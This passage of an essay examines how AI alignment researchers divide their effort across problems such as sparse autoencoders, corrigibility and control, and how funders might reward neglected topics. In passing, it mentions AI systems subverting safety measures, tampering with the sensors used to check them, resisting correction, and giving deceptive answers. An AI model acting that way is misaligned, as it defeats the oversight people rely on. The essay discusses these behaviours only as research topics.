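It is harder to tell how much researchers inferred from the number of people working on SAEs. The forum commenter who thought SAEs were half of the field was asking how seriously to take the results on random networks, and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were wrong. Their number would be good evidence only if they had reached their conclusions independently, but many had relied on the same founding papers, the same few mentors and the same automated scores, so they could all have been misled in the same way. Others in the discussion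 gave more useful answers by looking at the dictionaries and pointing out that the entries from random networks responded to single words.

The comment shows how easily someone can infer a method's quality from its popularity. It doesn't show that SAE researchers chose their topic that way, since the commenter wasn't one of them. To find out, we would need to know what researchers privately thought of SAEs when they started working on them, and whether any set aside doubts because others seemed confident.

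The end of the boom doesn't show whether a cascade or the audience effect drove it, either. A cascade should be fragile, while the audience effect should keep researchers on a topic despite some bad results. The DeepMind team left the topic soon after its own disappointing results, but major conferences were still publishing SAE papers in 2026, some of them criticisms and others attempts to find better uses for SAEs.

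The evidence about citations is mostly indirect. Early SAE papers have gained citations even from critical work, since Kantamneni, Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues all cite the founding papers they question. A researcher in 2024 could have expected a large audience whether or not the method succeeded, but this doesn't show whether anyone took up SAEs for that reason.

Some of the early work seems to have had little to do with academic promotion. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* acknowledges support from MATS and two philanthropic funders for individual team members. Anthropic published its founding study on its own website, and several later designs first appeared as blog posts or laboratory updates. The DeepMind team released its negative results as informal notes because it didn't think they would make a good paper. Someone mainly interested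 in citations would probably have preferred a formal publication, although researchers in this field also cite blog posts.

Unlike salaried staff at a large company, fellows and doctoral students often need a publication to get their next job. An SAE project offered them free tools, experienced mentors and an accepted way to show improvement. That would appeal to anyone who needed a paper soon, even if no employer looked at its citation count.

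To separate these motives, someone would have to compare citations to SAE papers with citations to other interpretability papers from the same months, by authors with similar records. It would also help to know when people in different kinds of jobs started and stopped working on SAEs. If citations were an important reason for that work, researchers whose careers depended on citations should have been slower to leave after March 2025 than equally well-informed colleagues whose careers didn't. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

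## Which alignment problems are crowded and which are neglected

A topic is crowded when some of its researchers could achieve more elsewhere, which can be true of a problem with three people and false of one with 200. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, suspected that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### What one more researcher adds

Suppose that alignment research consists of three problems with importance 5, 3 and 2. Suppose also that progress on each grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, so that going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. The value of everyone's work is then

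5 ln n₁ + 3 ln n₂ + 2 ln n₃

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of people on the three problems. A little extra work on a problem adds its importance divided by the number of people already there. The total is highest when this ratio is the same for all three problems, so 100 researchers should split 50, 30 and 20. If they have split 80, 15 and 5 instead, the ratios are far apart.

| Problem | Importance | Best number of people | Actual number | Value of a little extra work |
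|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 50 | 80 | 5 ÷ 80 = 0.0625 |
| Second | 3 | 30 | 15 | 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 |
| Third | 2 | 20 | 5 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |

A little more work adds 6.4 times as much on the third problem as on the first, even though the first is more important. A whole extra person adds about 5.9 times as much, because returns diminish even over one person's work. The field achieves only as much as 78 researchers would if they were well distributed across the problems.

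This assumes that the problems are equally *tractable*, meaning that the same extra effort brings the same progress on each. If the third problem is a tenth as tractable as the others, extra work on it is worth 0.04, less than extra work on the first. The best split is then about 61, 37 and 2, so the third problem is already crowded with five people. Adding the next researcher to the third problem rather than the first makes sense only if the third is at least 16 percent as tractable as the first.

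Researchers also differ in what they are good at, so someone who would be ten times as productive on the first problem should stay there, even if the average researcher would add more by switching. With logarithmic returns, the first few people on a problem add the most. But in Kitcher's case, a method achieves little until a critical mass of people has built the tools, so a lone newcomer to such a problem might add almost nothing even if a group of ten would be very valuable.

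### Who works on what

The most detailed public map of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, the team collected papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the forums where many of them write. A language model helped filter some 3,300 links, and people made the final selection of about 800. The team spent roughly two hours on each entry. For most research agendas, it also estimated the number of full-time equivalent staff, counting two half-time people as one.

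| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve models' behaviour by further training | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the computations inside a model | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs while a model is in use | 100 or more |
| Sparse coding, mainly SAEs | Break a model's activity down into concepts | 50–100 |
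| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to subvert safety measures | 5–50 |
| Corrigibility, two agendas | Make AI systems accept correction and shutdown | 1–10 each |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for an agent to be aligned | 3 |

Even after sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had lost favour at Google DeepMind, several times as many people worked on them as on corrigibility. But the headcount ranges are wide, so control could have as few people working on it as one of the corrigibility agendas or as many as sparse coding.

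According to a separate count in September 2025, AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time technical staff, and about 500 people worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The comparable figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. Technical staff therefore doubled while non-technical staff grew fivefold, so non-technical work is much less neglected relative to technical work than it was in 2022.

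The two sources define the field differently. Arb Research counts more than 500 people working on iterative alignment alone, because it includes the teams at AI companies that train models to behave as intended. The other count includes only 15 technical staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The size of the biggest agenda in alignment, hundreds of people or a few dozen, depends on whether making a commercial chatbot follow instructions counts as alignment research.

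The September count also puts each organisation in a single category. It lists about 120 people in interpretability and about eight in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. But the interpretability figure includes all 40 staff listed for Anthropic, which also has teams working on control, evaluations and the character of its models.

These numbers are probably out of date. The field grows by about 20 percent a year, according to Shallow Review, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved interpretability researchers towards more immediate problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's more recent *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists areas its contributors think people should study, such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI and verifying that systems work as specified. To find the neglected problems, one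 would also need to know how many people work in each area.

### Why papers and agendas are poor measures of effort

Counting papers is easier than counting people, but the two methods can give very different results. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts for sparse coding, 19 for the two corrigibility agendas and 18 for the two main branches of iterative alignment, which adjust models during and after their initial training. Corrigibility therefore gets slightly more attention than iterative alignment when measured by papers and posts, even though iterative alignment has at least 25 times as many staff.

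This is partly because company teams put much of their effort into products and publish little about it. OpenAI, for example, reports a large amount of its safety work in long documents that accompany its models, and each document might count as one publication. A theorist working alone may spend a few weeks on a forum post, which counts the same. The lists are also selective, so they don't include everything either group produced.

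Counting agendas has other drawbacks. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* shows how many agendas could help with each of 13 problems in AI alignment.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| A model's learned goals may fail to carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| An AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
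| Preventing catastrophe may need plans too complex for people to check | 0 |

The reviewers guessed which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded, and one agenda can appear under several problems. The learning-theoretic agenda, with three people, adds as much to the count for specifying values as sparse coding, with 50 to 100 people. Splitting either agenda in two would have raised the count without changing anyone's work.

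The problem that has no research agendas isn't necessarily neglected either. The list reflects one view of the field. Someone who expects safety to improve gradually may not think that preventing catastrophe will require a single incomprehensible plan, so they could reasonably choose not to work on this problem.

The reviewers say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. A researcher who spends a year trying to state a confusing problem clearly may publish nothing for them to collect, so the hardest problems may have somewhat more people working on them than the review suggests.

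Even with good staff figures, the formula above is only a rough guide. The two main interpretability agendas, reverse engineering and sparse coding, have between 150 and 300 people, and the two corrigibility agendas have between 2 and 20. If returns are logarithmic, the next researcher would add more to corrigibility unless interpretability is much more promising, taking importance and tractability together. The threshold is between 7.5 and 150 times as promising, depending on the true headcounts. Many researchers would say interpretability doesn't meet it. Others think nobody has a workable approach to corrigibility, in which case almost any ratio is possible.

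### Looking for keys under a streetlight

John Wentworth, who works on theories of how minds form concepts, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because solving them might be necessary for humanity to survive. He compares these researchers to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

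Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers get short grants. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves to work on governance. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue and people judge. He gets small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, but it is much harder for them to tell whether it matters.

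A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 10 percent of those on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easy one get results, and everyone else leaves the field. After one year, 50 people remain on the hard problem and 400 on the easy one. After two years, 5 and 320 remain. Nearly everyone still in the field works on the easy problem, even though the newcomers had no preference for it and nobody copied anyone else.

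This resembles O'Connor's model of laboratories, except that here the risk-takers have no occasional large success to save them. The same thing will happen without citations if a grant-maker asks only whether last year's money produced anything.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers also "flinch away" from hard problems. A researcher may notice that a powerful AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, see no way to begin, and turn to an easier version of the problem within seconds. Her colleagues treat the easier work as useful, so she may never ask whether it helps. Companies add a further bias, because a chief executive has an obvious reason to prefer an expert view that can be read as permitting the company to race to build advanced AI over one that implies it should stop.

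The essay explains how a field could come to neglect its hardest problems. Wentworth assumes that alignment has done so and refers readers to earlier writing. He also grants that, under the selection model, the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones.

One of the writers he refers to is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of theoretical alignment research. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend to many new situations while its alignment does not, so methods that worked until then will fail. He thinks most current proposals don't address this problem. If he is right, much of the field's steady progress has little value, because it concerns systems that haven't reached that point.

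### The case against interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that interpretability attracts too many junior researchers for what it is likely to achieve. At the end of a 2023 course run by ARENA, which trains people for technical safety work, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. Weekend research competitions on interpretability drew about three times as many participants as those on other safety topics. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were also over-represented.

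Segerie considered about twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI and argued that other methods would work better for most of them. For example, a company that discovered its model was deceiving people would more likely have done so by questioning the model than by examining its internal computations.

Segerie also objected to the hope of listing all of a model's concepts and checking them for danger, a hope that later drew many people to SAEs. Danger depends on how a model combines its concepts and acts on them. A model that represents guns might be planning to use one, or might only be able to recognise one in a photograph. Even with a complete list, researchers might therefore be unable to say whether the model was safe.

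Segerie's preferred alternatives included reading models' reasoning in plain English, testing for dangerous abilities, and technical work to support regulation. Segerie said efforts to keep that reasoning readable were generally very neglected. By 2025, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 100 people were working on chain-of-thought monitoring, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a list of neglected problems can go out of date within two years.

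The ARENA figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In the discussion of Segerie's essay, someone who had run the course explained that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants had spent a lot of time with interpretability researchers. The projects show what beginners found convenient for practice, and many of those beginners may have later worked on something else.

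### When easy problems are the right ones

Many researchers accept that they choose problems on which progress is easier, and think that they should. If nobody can tell whether an idea about a hard problem is right, a hundred people may work on the problem for years without making progress. An experiment on an existing model can at least show that a hypothesis is wrong. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sound prioritisation by tractability, though the reviewer agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem.

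Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to Segerie's demand that interpretability researchers explain in advance how their work would help. He pointed out that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought alignment researchers reason too much backwards from a desired outcome and not enough forwards from what they can learn. Segerie replied that this argument could be used to justify almost any line of research, so people still have to compare the merits of particular agendas. Segerie has a point, since the possibility of unexpected breakthroughs is a reason to work on corrigibility as well as interpretability, though it is a stronger reason where experiments can produce surprises. Ngo himself thought interpretability probably had too many junior researchers.

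One such surprise came in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect now known as *emergent misalignment*. The experiment used ordinary methods on existing models, but it bears on the hard question of how a model's goals carry over to new situations. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on the topic by the end of the year. Some of them may be running minor variations on earlier experiments, but the original experiment was worth doing.

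Tractable work can also make a hard problem easier, since a topic may be neglected only because nobody has built a tool or found a measurement for it. Some advocates of theory reply that the most important problems may have no easy starting point, and that researchers who look only for easy starting points will not notice when there are none.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary methods have helped. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned by several measures, such as how well they follow the written specifications of their behaviour. It adds that this improvement hasn't kept pace with the rising stakes. Soares has a different concern, which is that the methods could stop working later, in which case good behaviour in today's models would tell us little.

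Feedback also has to measure the right thing. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when interpretability must compete with simpler methods on practical tests, the work that scores well survives, whether or not it explains the model. SAE research had the same problem with its own measures.

### Problems that people avoid for good reasons

An agenda may be small because people looked at it carefully and found it unpromising. Many machine learning researchers point out that deep learning has advanced mainly through experiments, so they doubt that mathematics with little connection to real models will make those models safe. If they are right, theoretical work has low tractability, and it is reasonable that few researchers pursue it.

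MIRI's history may also have put people off agent foundations. A commenter on Wentworth's essay notes that MIRI promoted the topic and then in effect declared defeat, which led many to conclude that any similar approach was doomed. MIRI's researchers knew the subject well, so their pessimism is evidence. But if everyone else simply adopted their conclusion, the field's low opinion of agent foundations adds little to that evidence. This is the model of a famous laboratory choosing first and others following, except that here they follow it by avoiding a topic.

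Some advocates of theoretical work agree that experiments on current models are valuable, but argue that one more theorist would add more than one more experimenter because so few people work on theory. This is the right kind of argument because it compares the value of adding one researcher to each side. Whether it succeeds depends on how much a theorist can achieve, and the two camps disagree most about that.

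The two sides can therefore agree on how many people work on each problem and still disagree about which problems are neglected. Soares considers much current research unimportant because he expects it to fail on powerful systems. Sceptics of theory think agent foundations is hard to make progress on because they see no way to test it. Better surveys of the field would change few minds on either point. More people might change their minds if a theoretical result predicted something surprising about real models, or if a method kept working on much more capable models.

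### How far citations reach alignment researchers

Much of the field works outside the academic promotion system that makes citations valuable. University groups have only about a fifth of the technical staff in the September 2025 count, though the count probably misses academics who study safety without using the term. Many alignment researchers publish on forums, some under pseudonyms, and earn little or no credit in citation indexes for this work.

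Researchers at companies seem to have a good deal of freedom to choose their own topics. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Citations are one of several possible influences on their choices.

| Influence | How it could draw people to a popular topic | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | More authors need something to cite | People in academic careers favour the topic more than similar people elsewhere |
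| Hiring signals | A project demonstrates skills that employers can judge | Newcomers favour topics with transferable skills, even when few people cite the work |
| Mentors' interests | Newcomers work on what the available mentors know | Newcomers change topic when mentors do |
| Forum votes | Readers reward subjects that they already follow | Authors return to subjects that won votes, whether or not anyone cites them |

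Hiring signals probably have a large effect on which problems people choose. An interpretability project gives a student experience writing code and running experiments on neural networks, which is useful for many well-paid jobs. Companies also know how to evaluate such work. A year spent on the philosophy of corrigibility demonstrates much less to them, even if it was a better use of the time. However, hiring may not be the cause, since people who already enjoy machine learning may choose interpretability because it suits them.

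Segerie's account of getting interested in interpretability fits both possibilities. Segerie had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to use it, and took up interpretability without asking many questions. Segerie doesn't mention citations.

The influence of mentors is hard to separate from that of hiring signals, because the people who teach newcomers often work for the organisations that hire them. The ARENA participants had spent time with interpretability researchers, and a few mentors seem to have done much to make SAEs popular. A student who follows a mentor may also be indirectly following the mentor's citations, if those helped the mentor get the job.

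Forum votes reward different things from citations. They arrive within days and mostly from one community, so they may favour arguments its members already find interesting. They can also reward provocation, which one reviewer guessed was why Wentworth's essay won its 328 points. But votes may also help a neglected topic, because an essay on agent foundations can find readers at once, without waiting for enough other researchers to enter the field and cite it.

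Citations probably have the most influence on doctoral students and on fellows who hope for academic jobs. An announcement for a discussion of Segerie's essay lists attractions of interpretability, including that it is easy to teach, easy to start and publishable in regular scientific venues. A conference paper helps with academic jobs whether or not anyone cites it, so even the chance to publish is mainly a reason to choose publishable topics.

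The September count gives no sign that academics crowd into interpretability more than others do. About 13 percent of staff at university groups are in groups classed as interpretability, compared with about 21 percent of staff elsewhere, or 14 percent if Anthropic is excluded. We would expect the university share to be higher if citations were a major reason for interpretability's popularity. But the categories are too crude to rule out an effect of citations, and university groups may differ from companies in other ways, such as access to large models.

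Pressure to show results is much more widespread than pressure to be cited, because nonprofits and grant-makers also have to decide whom to keep. A funder who never looks at citation counts would still renew Bob's grant and not Alice's.

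## Ways to reward risky and neglected topics

In an example by Wentworth, an imaginary researcher named Alice leaves alignment research because she has nothing to show after a few months on a hard problem. A funder could have offered her a five-year grant, a secure job or extra money for choosing that problem, or judged her differently. These remedies address different causes of caution. A longer grant may help someone who is afraid of failing, but it won't do much for someone who would need new skills and equipment to change topic.

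All of these approaches are based on the assumption that a researcher's caution depends partly on circumstances, and Franzoni and Stephan think it does. They note that, among people in general, a stable attitude to risk accounts for only about half of the predicted variance in measures of risk-taking, and they expect scientists to become bolder or more careful as their positions change.

### Longer grants and more freedom

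James Rothman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2013, said that he had "five years of failure" before the first sign of success, and that the US government had been more willing to take risks on young scientists in the 1970s. At large American research universities, the median grant now provides $300,000 over three years, according to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023). A scientist with that grant who took as long as Rothman would have to apply for more money before the first sign of success.

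The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds biomedical scientists without tying them to particular projects. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI appointments lasted five years and the institute tolerated early failure, while NIH grants had shorter review cycles and goals set in advance. The team gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

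HHMI investigators published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96 percent more papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also had about 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Flops grew roughly in line with total output, so an individual paper was no more likely to be one, and the increase is weak evidence that the investigators took more risks. The finding that they were more likely to change the direction of their research is better evidence.

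The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the funding from HHMI's skill in choosing people. Its selection committees may have recognised promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, and some investigators may have been about to make a discovery anyway. Choosing scientists with strong records reduces the danger that guaranteed money will reward idleness, the central problem in Gross and Bergstrom's model. But it directs the money to people who have already succeeded, and Katalin Karikó would have been unlikely to get any in the 1990s.

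HHMI grants were also larger, longer and less restrictive than NIH grants, so it is unclear which of these features mattered. Myers and Tham tried to separate the effects of size and length by asking professors at 150 American institutions how they would respond to a hypothetical grant, with the amount and duration varied at random. Randomization removes the selection problem, but people may not do what they say they would.

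Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue riskier projects, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants also made professors less inclined to speed up their work, whether or not they had tenure. Larger grants tended to make professors expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to choose something less related to it. So a funder who wants variety might do better with many small grants than with a few large ones.

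All these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent, about as much as a funder realistically might, changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Professors also cared much more about money than time, and on average would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year. If a funder pays for longer grants by making them much smaller, many researchers may not want them.

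Letting researchers redirect a grant costs less than extending it. Drew Weissman paid for some of his early work with Karikó from an existing NIH grant that had no direct connection to messenger RNA (as Franzoni and colleagues describe), so no panel had to approve the idea first.

### Job security

Tenure protects researchers from losing their jobs over a failed project. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines. The academics' output typically rose until just before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology but fell in fields such as mathematics and sociology. After tenure, they also produced more novel work but fewer highly cited papers.

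When the team compared people at the same career stage who had received tenure in different years, these changes still came at tenure, so ageing alone doesn't explain them. This supports the view that insecure jobs discourage unusual research, and it fits Myers and Tham's finding that longer grants make only tenured professors bolder.

The fall in highly cited papers is harder to explain, since Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely to become some of the most cited. Papers written after tenure may need more time to be recognised. Academics may also have used up their best ideas before tenure, put in less effort afterwards, or turned to questions that interest few others. Employers who rewarded only citations might conclude that tenure had made their staff worse, even if it had led them to explore more.

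Tenure gives researchers the freedom to pursue risky topics, but it commits the university to a job that may last for decades, and researchers get it only after years of building skills and equipment for safer work. In alignment research, about four-fifths of technical staff work outside university groups, so tenure reforms would not affect them.

### Paying scientists to change topic

In Kleinberg and Oren's example, raising the credit for the neglected problem by just over 12.5 percent was enough to draw one of two researchers to it. But the example leaves out the effort and expense of switching problems. Researchers often have to learn new methods, and in biomedicine a single piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000.

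Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. NIH sometimes sets aside funds for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours, and invites applications. Myers looked at which scientists applied, how much money was available and how close the topic was to each scientist's earlier papers.

To measure closeness, Myers used software that compares the topics in two documents, a and b. In simplified form,

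similarity(a, b) = sum over topics of (weight in a × weight in b)

A topic has more weight if a document mentions it often and few other documents in the literature do. Sharing a topic that appears in one paper in 100 adds 25 times as much to two documents' similarity as sharing one that appears in one paper in four, if they mention both topics equally often. Two papers on the same rare virus therefore count as close, while two papers that both mention DNA may not.

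Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a very similar next project. A typical next project would be a little less similar, such as a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The team would need about four times as much expected NIH funding to be as happy with the DNA vaccine project as with the dengue trial. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at an extra $1 million a year. Yet both projects are vaccine trials in monkeys, and moving from sparse autoencoders to the mathematics of corrigibility would probably be a much bigger change.

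Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A funder could quadruple it by raising the chance from 10 to 40 percent without making the grant any larger. Scientists who cared only about expected funding would value this as much as a grant four times the size, and risk-averse scientists should value it more. The funder has to pay for the additional grants, but gets more people working on the topic.

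Winning a grant changed what scientists worked on, but only temporarily. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. Myers also estimated that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, while a typical call offered only $2–3 million in total.

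These estimates may not apply to every topic. NIH staff told Myers that they use such calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may already have had reasons to dislike those areas, so it would cost more to move them there than to an average topic. The estimates are still relevant to a funder interested in neglected problems, because that funder would also be trying to move scientists into unpopular areas.

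Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the high cost per scientist.

The cheapest way to fill a neglected area is probably to find people who already work close to it. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity to past work had much more influence than money on who applied. Being in the closest 1 percent of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Doctoral students may also be cheaper to attract, since they have less specialised knowledge to abandon. Funders could also pay established scientists for the time it takes to retrain, which Myers says hardly any major funder does.

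### Changing how committees judge research

A longer citation window would reduce the penalty for slow recognition. A committee could, for example, look only at papers at least five years old. This is practical for choosing a full professor or a prizewinner, but a candidate for a first permanent job may have no papers that old. Nobody seems to have tested whether a longer window changes what researchers choose to study.

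*Field adjustment* compares a paper's citations with those of other papers in the same field or on the same topic. It removes the advantage of a large audience only if the categories are narrow, and even Bao and colleagues' 30 machine learning topics may have been too broad. But with very narrow categories, the best paper on a question that no longer matters would rank as high as the best paper on an urgent one, so researchers would have less reason to leave an exhausted topic.

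Evaluators could also measure novelty directly. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, use a simple model to argue that science has stagnated because citations became the main way to evaluate scientists. They suggest that academic search engines also report how far a researcher's papers explore newer ideas, and that universities and funders use this information. This proposal is untested, and researchers could probably game such a measure by mentioning new terms in otherwise ordinary papers. Another untested proposal is for conferences to limit the share of the reviewing that their most prolific authors do.

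Several funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the proposals they consider too weak before any lots are drawn. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 to choose among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when a panel can't separate proposals of similar quality, and the British Academy began a trial with its small grants in 2022.

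A partial lottery limits the harm done when reviewers make fine distinctions in favour of safe work, but it helps risky proposals only if they reach the draw. In the earlier example with three reviewers, the safe proposal averaged 7, and the risky one averaged 6.7 despite a 10 from one reviewer. The risky proposal has the same chance as the safe one if the draw includes every proposal averaging at least 6.5, but no chance if the threshold is 7. To avoid excluding such proposals, a funder could also admit any proposal that receives top marks from one reviewer.

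Most of the evidence on these lotteries concerns fairness and whether researchers accept them. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to the New Zealand programme and found that 63 percent supported a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40 percent did for other grants. To test whether lotteries lead to riskier research, a funder could randomly assign comparable calls to a lottery or ordinary ranking, then compare both the proposals submitted and the proposals funded under each.

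Researchers would also lose less from a failed project if they could publish it. Some journals now offer *Registered Reports*, in which reviewers judge the question and method before anyone knows the results, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, but its size suggests that many negative results otherwise go unpublished.

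The format doesn't necessarily make risky topics attractive. Reviewers still have to approve a plan, and they seem to be most suspicious of novelty when judging plans. Negative results may also get few citations. With the chemistry figures used earlier, a jump had to succeed 58 percent of the time to match a safe project. If every failed project, safe or risky, could become a paper with 2 citations, the required success rate would fall only to about 53 percent. Employers would have to value well-conducted failures for their own sake to lower it much further.

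Publishing a failed experiment is probably more useful to other researchers than to the person who ran it, since it can save them from repeating the experiment or joining an information cascade.

### What alignment funders have tried

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months and said more was available if the proposals were good enough. Applicants could begin with a statement of about 300 words, so proposing something unusual took less work.

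The list was broad but did not concentrate on the smallest topics. Seven of the 21 areas were under model transparency, which includes interpretability. Two concerned theoretical or first-principles reasons for trusting a model, and one was for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems. How far the programme widened the field depends on how the funder divided the money and what the recipients would have done without it, neither of which can be learned from the list alone.

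The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with an international group of public, philanthropic and corporate backers. The fund began with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing. OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and the project had selected about 60 proposals from eight countries.

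Its research agenda presents alignment problems in the terms of other disciplines, including cryptography, complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. Myers's results suggest that this is sensible, because newcomers can stay closer to the work they already do. Complexity theorists, for example, already study how a weak computer can check the answers of a much more powerful one, which is related to the question of how people could check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do. The project may therefore need less money to attract researchers than it would take to move a vaccine scientist into brain research.

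The software company AE Studio follows a strategy it calls "neglected approaches", trying several unusual ideas instead of joining one of the larger research agendas. One idea is to train a model to have similar internal activity when it processes information about itself and about others, in the hope of making it less deceptive. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu and colleagues found that this reduced a small language model's deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.2 percent. The test used simple scenarios, so the result is a better reason to run more experiments than to expect the method to make a highly capable model honest.

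It is too early to judge the lasting effect of the Alignment Project's first grants on the field. Funders could prepare for a later evaluation by recording now the topics of strong applicants who narrowly missed out. In a few years, they could follow Myers's approach with NIH and check whether the successful applicants were still working on alignment and whether the others had entered the field anyway.

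### When a list of neglected topics attracts a crowd

When a funder publishes a list of neglected topics, everyone who reads it has the same reason to switch to them. Researchers may then crowd into a topic without copying one another. They may also switch before the funding is available if they expect others to follow and cite their work, as in Olszewski's model. The list may also soon be out of date, as Segerie's was on chain-of-thought monitoring.

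In the earlier example with three problems, of importance 5, 3 and 2, overshooting might occur if a funder announces that the third problem is neglected and 30 of the 100 researchers move to it from the first.

| Problem | Best number of people | Before the call | After the call | Value of a little extra work after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 80 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Second | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.20 |
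| Third | 20 | 5 | 35 | 0.06 |

The third problem is now the most crowded, and 15 of the people on it would do more good on the second. Even so, the field is better off than before, with about 60 percent of the gain that a perfect reallocation would have brought. A new crowd therefore does not by itself show that a call was a mistake, although a funder who kept promoting the third problem would start to do harm.

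NIH's experience suggests that established scientists may not stay with a funded topic for long, since the effect of a grant on their topics faded within about five years. Newcomers could stay longer. A doctoral student who enters alignment through a funding call may build a career on it and later train others in it, and by then switching topics would be hard.

Funders can reduce the risk by limiting the number of grants on each topic, publishing how many people they already support on it, and revising the list every year. They can also reserve some money for unlisted topics. That would leave room for problems the funders haven't thought of, but reviewers would have to judge unfamiliar plans, and reviewers in the Harvard experiment gave the most novel plans lower scores.
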